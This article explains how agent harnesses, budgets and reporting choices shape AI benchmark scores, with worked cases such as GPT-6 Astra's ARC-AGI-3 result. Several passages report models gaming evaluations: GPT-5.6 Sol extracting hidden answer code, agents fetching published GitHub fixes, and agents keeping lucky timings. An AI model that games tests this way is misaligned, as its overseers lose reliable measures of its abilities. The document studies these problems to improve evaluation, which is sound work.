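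According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the team begins with elicitation, trying a new model on a small development set of tasks. It uses these tasks to choose among ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex and other harnesses, and makes changes to prevent spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set, and checks the results for cheating and for signs that the token budget was too small.

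The separate test set reduces the risk of fitting the harness to the tasks that count toward the score. But METR may choose different harnesses for different models, so a small gap between two time horizons is weak evidence about which model is better. Preliminary results had suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so using only one harness might have underrated one of the models.

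An outside tester can't always tell whether the elicitation was good enough. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation and the model's expected capabilities. A developer usually knows more than an outsider about which tools and prompts suit its model, but it has an interest in the result.

Strong elicitation can also bring out cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in that harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

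METR considered neither figure a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It also believes that a harness's prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A tester who changes the harness therefore has to check again for cheating before treating a higher score as evidence of greater ability.

### When tuning fits the test

Experiments with automatic tuning justify Epoch AI's warning about tuning a harness to the test. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly revised a harness using training tasks from Terminal-Bench. The researchers chose the version that did best on validation tasks, then tested it on tasks not used in the tuning. The original and tuned harnesses both averaged 63.2%.

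Other tuned harnesses have kept some of their gains on other benchmarks. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to tune a harness on Terminal-Bench 2, raising its score from 69.7% to 77.0%. Without further changes, the tuned harness also beat the original on SWE-bench Verified. Harnesses tuned by two rival methods did worse there than the original and used 11 to 29% more tokens, because they added advice from Terminal-Bench to every prompt.

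In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent overfitting by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. They kept only corrections that relied on evidence from the current task and dropped those that depended on a particular solution. They used 300 session records from outside the test benchmarks and report gains for strong agents on several benchmarks.

These results suggest that tuning can produce general improvements, but a higher score on the tuning tasks doesn't show that it has done so. A tester who reports a tuned score therefore needs to measure it on tasks that weren't used for tuning or for choosing the final version.

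### Varying the harness

Testing every model in every harness lets evaluators answer the most questions. They can compare the models' scores in a common harness, their best scores and their averages, and see whether the ranking changes with the harness. The smallest such test uses two models and two harnesses. Zhang and colleagues advise choosing harnesses that differ in something likely to matter, such as how they manage context or recover from errors.

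The drawback is cost. Zhang and colleagues' grid cost about $216 in model fees, compared with about $67 for testing the three models in the improved harness alone. That is affordable for 100 short repair tasks, but the same threefold increase may be too much for long tasks or expensive models. Each extra harness also needs an adapter, and each extra pairing needs reruns.

A smaller experiment may be enough for many papers. Gorinova and colleagues suggest that each leaderboard submission include at least one comparison that changes something other than the model, such as the harness, against a fixed baseline. Such a comparison can reveal that a score is fragile, but not whether a rival model's score is equally fragile.

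### Score against expenditure

All of these scores depend on how much the agent may spend. In July 2026, METR described a way to compare agents using the whole curve of score against spending. It writes s_A(x) for agent A's score after spending x in money, tokens or time. Changing the harness can change this curve even if the model stays the same.

In a made-up example, one model runs in two harnesses:

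| Spending per task | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 40% |
| $5 | 55% | 55% |
| $20 | 56% | 66% |

Harness 1 leads Harness 2 by 10 points at $1 per task and trails it by 10 at $20. Harness 1 also reaches 50% at a lower cost, but its score curve has nearly levelled off, while Harness 2 might improve further with a larger budget. Publishing only the $5 scores would hide all of this. A single score is enough only if both curves level off well below the chosen budget.

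The curves can also include people. If s_H(x) is the score a human expert reaches with expenditure x, the expenditure horizon is the largest x at which the agent does at least as well as the human:

sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

Beyond that budget, the human gives better results for the same money. The measure assumes that agents do better than humans at small budgets and worse at large ones. If agents do better at every budget, the measure has no finite value.

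METR (2026) tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then started six AI agents from a record-setting version of the program that trained in about 86 seconds. The agents' expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,000.

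METR says its harness was probably inefficient. The agents had continuous access to a cluster of powerful processors, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. But a cheaper harness wouldn't necessarily change the horizon much. If an agent's progress stops at a 1% speed-up, a human needs about $2,500 to match it, whether the agent spent $500 or $1,000. A harness that helped the agent find further improvements would change the horizon more.

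Taking the best result so far also made some curves too optimistic. The final programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were no faster than the starting version when METR measured them again. Their apparent progress came from lucky timings that the agents had kept. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

METR also notes that an agent may work differently if it expects a large budget, so intermediate scores from one long run may differ from the scores of separate runs with smaller limits. Ideally, the harness should tell the agent its budget and how its work will be scored.

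METR has since used a budgeted version of the task in a safety assessment. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on the NanoGPT task and information from Anthropic. With only one main task, a harness that happened to suit it could strongly affect the conclusion.

### Models that learned one harness

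A common harness seems fair if the models are equally new to it, but developers may have trained some of them on records of work in that very harness. Thangarajah and colleagues tested four such fine-tuned models and the models they came from on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows two of the fine-tuned models, both trained on OpenHands records, each to the right of its base model. The scores are in per cent:

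| Harness | Qwen3-32B (base) | SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 29.0 | 52.6 | 25.2 | 49.7 |
| Claude Code | 23.2 | 44.2 | 26.8 | 46.0 |
| OpenCode | 18.4 | 8.4 | 27.6 | 35.8 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 8.0 | 37.6 | 14.0 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. Fine-tuning had added 24.5 points to the base model's score in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego's fall to 8.4% in OpenCode has a simpler cause, which is that OpenCode couldn't read the format of most of the model's tool calls.

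Thangarajah and colleagues took the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores from earlier reports but ran the other harnesses themselves, so some of the gaps may reflect different test conditions. Fine-tuning, their suggested explanation for the dependence on the harness, also doesn't account for all of it. The original Qwen3-32B kept only 28% of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent, while the fine-tuned SWE-Lego kept 71%. Fine-tuning widened the gap in points between the best and worst harness, but in this case it reduced the share of the OpenHands score that the model lost in mini-SWE-agent.

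Training on records in several formats didn't solve the problem for another model, Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1. It scored about 50% in both OpenHands and Claude Code, but only 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

Thangarajah and colleagues believe that models learn a harness's planning habits, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. They trained a model on 576 successful Claude Code sessions, each with an explicit plan. Its score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They conclude that the model learned a transferable skill. The gains in the other two harnesses support this, but they were much smaller than the gain in Claude Code, and 1.6 points is about the size of ordinary variation between runs.

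*CoTrace* (2026) describes a project that improved a model and its harness together. In mini-SWE-agent, three saved versions of the model solved 34.7%, 24.7% and 36.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite. The weakest version solved 35.0% in the harness developed with it, and the number of tasks on which it submitted no patch fell from 155 to 64. Its lower score in mini-SWE-agent was largely due to these missing patches.

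After such training, it is unclear what a score for "the model alone" would mean. The weights contain both programming skill and habits that work in a particular harness, and no test can run the weights without some software around them. In a common harness, a model's score may depend partly on how familiar the harness is to it, while a score from its native harness doesn't show how much of the skill would carry over to other harnesses.

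A more useful question is which harness the model will run in. Users can expect the Nebius model to score about 50% on tasks like these in OpenHands, but about 20% in mini-SWE-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues recommend that developers publish a score in at least one harness they didn't use for training, and preferably several.

### Matching the harness to the question

| Question | Harness rule | What to report |
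|---|---|---|
| Which model is better under equal conditions? | One common harness, fixed in advance; a second of a different design if possible | Each model's score in each harness, and the uncertainty of the difference |
| Which agent should we buy? | The exact model and harness on offer, on the buyer's own tasks | Success rate, full cost and consistency across reruns |
| Could the model do something dangerous? | Several harnesses, tuned on separate tasks, with a generous budget | Best score on unseen tasks as a lower bound, the elicitation effort and any cheating |
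| Does the ranking depend on the harness? | Every model in every harness, at least two of each | All the scores, the interaction and the variation between reruns |
| Will the model work in other harnesses? | Several, including one the developer did not use for training | A separate score for each, and the share of attempts with no valid answer |
| Does a tuned harness work better in general? | Original and tuned harness with the same model, on tasks unused in tuning | Difference in score and in cost |
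| What does a larger budget buy? | The same harness at several budgets, with the agent told its limit | Score at each budget, including the cost of experiments |

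## Reporting how a score was produced and checking the report

Readers can interpret a score only if they know what the harness did. A score for "Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-bench Verified" could come from a harness with or without web access and with a limit of 50 or 300 steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore want every agent score to come with a harness card, a form that describes the harness in seven layers.

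### Filling in a harness card

The table shows a completed card for one of Liu and Han's runs, with Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode on 447 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. This pairing scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses.

| Layer | What the card asks for | OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Machine set-up, network access, time and step limits, how grading starts | One container per attempt; access only to the model and a mirror of software packages; 300 steps; five hours; tests run after the agent exits |
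| Tool | Tools, their descriptions, the form of error messages | Shell, file reading and editing, search, web fetching, helper agents; search program installed in advance |
| Context | Maximum length, compression, retrieval, lasting memory | Up to 98,000 tokens of input; history compressed at about 78,000 |
| Scheduling | The agent's loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation | Does not continue a reply that reaches its length limit |
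| Observability | What the harness logs, and whether others can audit failures | Full session records, to be released with the paper |
| Verification | Checks on the model's output, such as self-checking or running tests | None described apart from the benchmark's own tests |
| Governance | Permissions, limits on side effects, points where a human must approve | Network restricted to the list above; other settings as shipped |

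The governance layer can affect the score as well as safety, because a harness that waits for a human's permission can stall in an automated test. The observability layer doesn't change the score, but it determines what anyone can check afterwards.

The card has no obvious place for the setting that probably hurt this run most, which is OpenCode's limit of 32,000 tokens per reply. Zhang and colleagues put their own reply limit, 4,096 tokens, in a separate table of model settings. Gorinova and colleagues would have leaderboards require the model, the harness version, a hash that identifies the environment, and the version of the dataset. For this run, a useful supplement to the card would add:

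- OpenCode version 1.18.30 or 1.18.31
- the model served with vLLM 0.27.1 at 16-bit precision, with thinking on and no sampling settings sent
- the 32,000-token limit on each reply
- one run, with 445 of the 447 tasks scored.

The memory and processing power of each container belong there too, since they can change an agent's score by several points.

Readers can tell from a short card that two harnesses differ, but they can't rebuild either one from it. Zhang and colleagues' short card for their full harness has one line per layer, while their complete specification has 25 rows. Only the complete specification shows that the full harness rejects an empty patch and the minimal one accepts it. An empty patch can't repair anything, so rejecting it may give the model another chance.

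Zhang and colleagues also propose three measurements from the session logs. Recovery rate is the probability that an agent returns to useful work within k steps of a detected error. Context retention is the share of the relevant files, tests and constraints still in the model's context at each step. Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and the model receiving a correction. They did not calculate any of these for their own grid, so nobody yet knows how well the measurements explain differences in score.

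Testers still fill in the cards themselves. A company could try ten harnesses, report only the best score and truthfully describe the harness that produced it. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not prevent this.

### Reading the launch scores of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* announced the model on 3 September 2026. Its tables cover about 40 tests and, for many of them, also list scores for models from Anthropic and Google. The figures here are from the page as it stood on 5 September, except where an earlier version is mentioned.

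OpenAI notes that each score is the highest achieved at any reasoning effort level. If runs varied as much as they typically do on SWE-bench Verified, taking the best of six equally good effort levels would inflate a score by about 1.9 points on average. OpenAI ran its own models in a research environment or through its API, so the results may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. It does not name the harness for most rows, and it gives no margins of error.

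The most widely repeated row is for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. OpenAI lists Astra at 99.9%, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it ran Astra in its own harness, which changes two settings.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two changes to the harness raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. The benchmark's standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model has to work out the game again each time. It also drops the oldest messages once the history exceeds 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them.

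The non-profit organisation that runs the benchmark tested Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for games that are not public. The costs here are rounded to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's context features | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's context features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
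| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

OpenAI's features raised the score and lowered the cost at every level of reasoning effort. With them, the score barely depended on effort, whereas in the standard harness it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across effort levels. A report that gave the effort level but not the harness would omit the more important setting.

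OpenAI argues that its settings are fairer because ChatGPT and its coding product Codex use them. ARC Prize replies that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models through the same minimal interface, and the other tests a model with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them.

Both positions are reasonable, but OpenAI's row combines a score from one harness with scores from the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. It also reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, so most of the 70-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 in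 OpenAI's row could be due to the harness.

Other rows differ in less visible ways:

| Test | Astra | Compared with | Difference in conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, on exploiting known software flaws | 42.4% | Claude Fable 5.1, 30.4% | OpenAI lifted the six-hour limit for its own models; the Fable score comes from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| BenchCAD | 95.9% | Claude Fable 5.1, 84.3% | The Claude scores reflect three changes to the test |
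| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 47.5% | Astra received extra advice on writing clean code |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | Claude Fable 5.1, 58.1% | OpenAI tested the Claude models itself, with its own GPT-5.4 as grader; Claude Opus 5 stood in when Fable refused |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 64.6% | Claude Fable 5.1, 52.6% | The scores come from several testers |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | Claude Fable 5.1, 65.7 | One outside tester |

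The last row is the safest comparison because Artificial Analysis, an independent company, tested both models. It is also one of the few rows where Astra loses to Fable 5.1. HealthBench Professional is the next safest because OpenAI tested both models, although one of them is its own.

The ExploitGym difference may matter little, because OpenAI's models can finish most tasks within six hours. OpenAI says that it did not tune the FrontierCode advice to the test and that Codex uses a similar message. But the note applies only to Astra, so the advice could account for part of its 5.8-point lead over Sol.

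Readers can identify the sources of the Terminal-Bench-Science row only from other documents. The scores of 22.4% for Sol, 21.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 30.0% for Claude Opus 5 match those that Terminal-Bench published from its own runs, which used Codex for Sol and Claude Code for the Claude models. The score for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's figure, as reported by R&D World. Anthropic puts the standard error at 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. If Astra's standard error is also about 4 points, the standard error of the difference is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, and Astra's 12-point lead is about twice that. The lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the row doesn't show how much of it comes from the harness.

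### Scores that changed after publication

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the launch page. Five measures changed on the first day, and some changed again on the next. Astra's reported rate of hallucination (false statements) on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2.0% and back to 4.2%.

A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published page gave 99.9%. This change probably came from the choice of effort level, since ARC Prize's results show 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort.

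On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Fable 5.1's score went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and back to 87.8% by 5 September. These percentages fit a test of 41 problems, with 36, 32, 34 and 36 solved, so the fall of nearly ten points was a difference of only four problems. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 problems, four more than Fable's final figure. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable did, McNemar's test would give p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so this row alone doesn't establish that Astra is better at mathematics.

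Sol's score on a set of recent browser flaws rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, then returned to 5.5%. OpenAI told Forlini that the higher score came from a reasoning level customers can't buy. According to the later footnote, the lower score is an artefact of the test's 300-turn limit, which customers would not face. Readers need both facts to interpret either score.

OpenAI explained the revisions by saying that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some of the revisions helped Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal before a launch, but companies should report what changed in the test when they revise a score.

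Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 opens with a dated list of corrections. One of them changes the effort level reported for Fable 5's best result on the Vending-Bench test from "max" to "high". A list like this takes a few minutes to write and spares readers from comparing archived pages.

A report can also disclose too little for readers to interpret a score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that Astra's system card does not give the number of questions in the internal hallucination test. Without that number, readers cannot calculate whether a change from 4.2% to 2.0% is larger than chance would explain.

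### Whether the name refers to the model people can use

The M in B(M, H) can also be ambiguous. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it reached second place. The public version later ranked around 32nd. According to Forlini, Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

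No description of the harness would have revealed this, because the difference was in the model. A report therefore needs to state the exact model version and whether the public can use it.

Safety filters have since created a less deliberate form of the problem. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic screens prompts to Claude Fable 5 for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5 never receives a flagged prompt, and the user gets either a refusal or an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

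Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much such substitutions can change a score. Vals AI, an independent tester, let two older Claude models take over when Fable 5.1 refused. The combination scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but counting every attempt with a substitute as a failure lowers the score to 79.03%. Those percentages correspond to 227 and 211 successes out of 267, so 16 of the 23 attempts that involved a substitute succeeded. The higher score suits a customer whose software switches models the same way. The lower one is closer to what Fable 5.1 does without help, although it counts a refusal as a lack of ability.

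### Published logs and independent reruns

The easiest way to let others check a score is to publish the result of every task. They can then recalculate the score, count the tasks on which two runs differ and apply a paired test. Replays allow closer checking. For example, ARC Prize publishes a replay of each ARC-AGI-3 game, which shows every action the model took.

Logs from commercial products are often incomplete. Liu and Han plan to release full session records from mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, but only the tool calls and results from Claude Code. Logs also can't show how many other runs a company made and didn't report.

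A rerun by the benchmark's operator deals with that problem, because the operator decides how many runs count. Terminal-Bench tested models three times on each of the 70 science tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 21.4% in Terminal-Bench's runs and 24.7% in Anthropic's, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0% and 29.0%. Both differences are within the standard error that Anthropic reported.

ARC Prize has a detailed written policy for its reruns. It reports the cost at public prices, labels the harness, and discloses any tools it enables behind the model. Staff with a personal interest in a developer, such as shares, must stay out of decisions about that developer's models. A panel of three academics reviews the methods but not each result. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so it reports no measure of how much the score could vary by chance.

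Outsiders who want a place on the verified leaderboard face stricter rules. They must publish the full solution as open source and package it so that ARC Prize can start it with one click and finish the run within 12 hours. ARC Prize reads the code, then runs it on tasks the entrants have not seen. It accepts the score only if the results on public and unseen tasks are within 3 points of each other for ARC-AGI-2, or 15 for ARC-AGI-3. A larger gap could mean the entrants had fitted their system to the public tasks. If ARC Prize finds manipulation, it can remove the result, announce the removal and ban the entrant.

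A rerun has a blind spot, however. If the set-up lets the model cheat, the operator will get the same high score again.

### Why someone has to read the transcripts

Liu and Han found such a case in their own early runs, when agents could still use the web. They searched the agents' tool calls for signs that an agent had retrieved the published human fix from GitHub, such as the patch from a commit or the corrected file. Of 439 attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, 312 (71%) had fetched the fix, and in all but two of those the agent then edited a file.

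Of the attempts that had fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The difference may overstate the benefit of looking up the fix, because fixes for easy tasks may also be easier to find. But it is large enough to invalidate a comparison. If 71% of attempts fetch the fix and pass at a rate of 96%, and the rest pass at a rate of 71%, the overall score is about 89%, or 18 points higher than without the web.

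The Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts, so giving every model the same web access would have favoured the DeepSeek and Qwen models, even in a common harness. None of the usual safeguards would have caught this, because the patches applied cleanly, the grader correctly passed them, and a harness card would have recorded only that the agent had network access.

Liu and Han discarded these scores and blocked web access at the network instead of banning it in the prompt. Blocking access is more reliable than asking the model not to look, and it leaves fewer violations for an auditor to find. It isn't possible for benchmarks that test how well an agent uses the web, so their testers have to keep reading transcripts.

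### Fixed inputs with expected outputs

The strictest kind of check has a known right answer, like the test streams in H.264.1. Moonshot AI's check of companies that serve its Kimi models comes close, because it uses a fixed set of prompts. A harness could have a similar test if the tester replaced the model with a script that always gives the same replies. The harness should then do exactly what its card states:

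| Scripted reply | What to check against the card |
|---|---|
| A reply cut off at the length limit | Whether the harness asks the model to continue |
| A call to a tool that does not exist | Which error message the harness returns |
| A command that prints 100,000 lines | How much of the output the model would see |
| A request for a page on GitHub | Whether the network blocks it |

The first test would have exposed OpenCode's handling of long replies in seconds, without running 447 repair tasks. The fourth would have revealed that Liu and Han's early agents could reach the published fixes. Passing all of the tests would show that the harness matches its description, but not that the harness is good or that a reported score is right.

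Established computing benchmarks combine tests of this kind with rules about the implementation. MLPerf Inference measures how fast a computer runs AI models. In its closed division, every entrant must run an equivalent of the same reference model and may not retrain it, so that differences in speed come from the hardware and software. The open division allows other models and retraining. All entrants use the same program to send the queries and record the times. One compliance test checks that the answers from the timed run match those from the run that measures accuracy, because an entrant could otherwise give fast but wrong answers in the timed run. Another repeats the same query many times, and an unusual gain in speed suggests that the system is reusing stored answers.

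An agent benchmark could have the same two divisions, one with a common harness and one open to any harness. ARC Prize's two labelled harnesses are a step toward this.

The rules of SPEC CPU, a long-running test of processors and compilers, allow a compiler optimisation only if it also helps programs outside the benchmark. In 2024, SPEC found that versions of an Intel compiler used advance knowledge of one benchmark program to speed it up, and it attached a notice of non-compliance to more than 2,600 published results.

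SPEC could identify those results because each one lists the compiler and its version. This is a strong practical argument for listing the harness version with each score. Testers often discover faults long after publication, as Zheng and colleagues did with the human repairs left in some SWE-bench-style containers. If every score lists its versions, the operator can mark only the affected scores.

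### What checking costs

Independent reruns of agents can be expensive. The twelve Astra runs in the table above cost about $359,000 at public prices. ARC Prize's policy limits a run to $10,000, yet even the cheapest of the twelve cost about $17,300. Donated credits may have paid for some of this, since ARC Prize accepts them from developers who agree to have no influence on the testing. An operator that depends on such credits may still find it hard to test models from a company that doesn't offer them.

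Checking a closed model's score can also leak the test, because the operator has to send the tasks to the developer's computers. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep the tasks, but still calls them "semi-private" because some leakage is possible. It plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year and watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks for signs that the semi-private ones have leaked.

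A developer's safety rules can conflict with this protection. Users of Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, some evaluators withheld their private questions for that reason, so parts of their tests have no score for the model. Publishing full transcripts creates a similar risk because they contain the questions and often the answers. An operator can instead publish the logs for a small sample of tasks and retire those tasks from the test.

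Companies also have commercial reasons to keep a harness secret, since its prompts and methods may be part of what they sell. An operator can still check some things about a secret harness by running it as a sealed program, recording its version, and monitoring its network traffic and file changes. The company could also show an auditor the full details under a confidentiality agreement.

Regulators may get more information than the public. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, covers tests for severe risks from the most capable models. Under the code, developers should run these tests with tools and harnesses that match what users, including malicious ones, could realistically build. They should also give the EU's AI Office random samples of the tests' inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents developers from choosing only the transcripts that look good.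 Leaderboard operators could easily adopt the same rule and draw the sample themselves after a run has finished.
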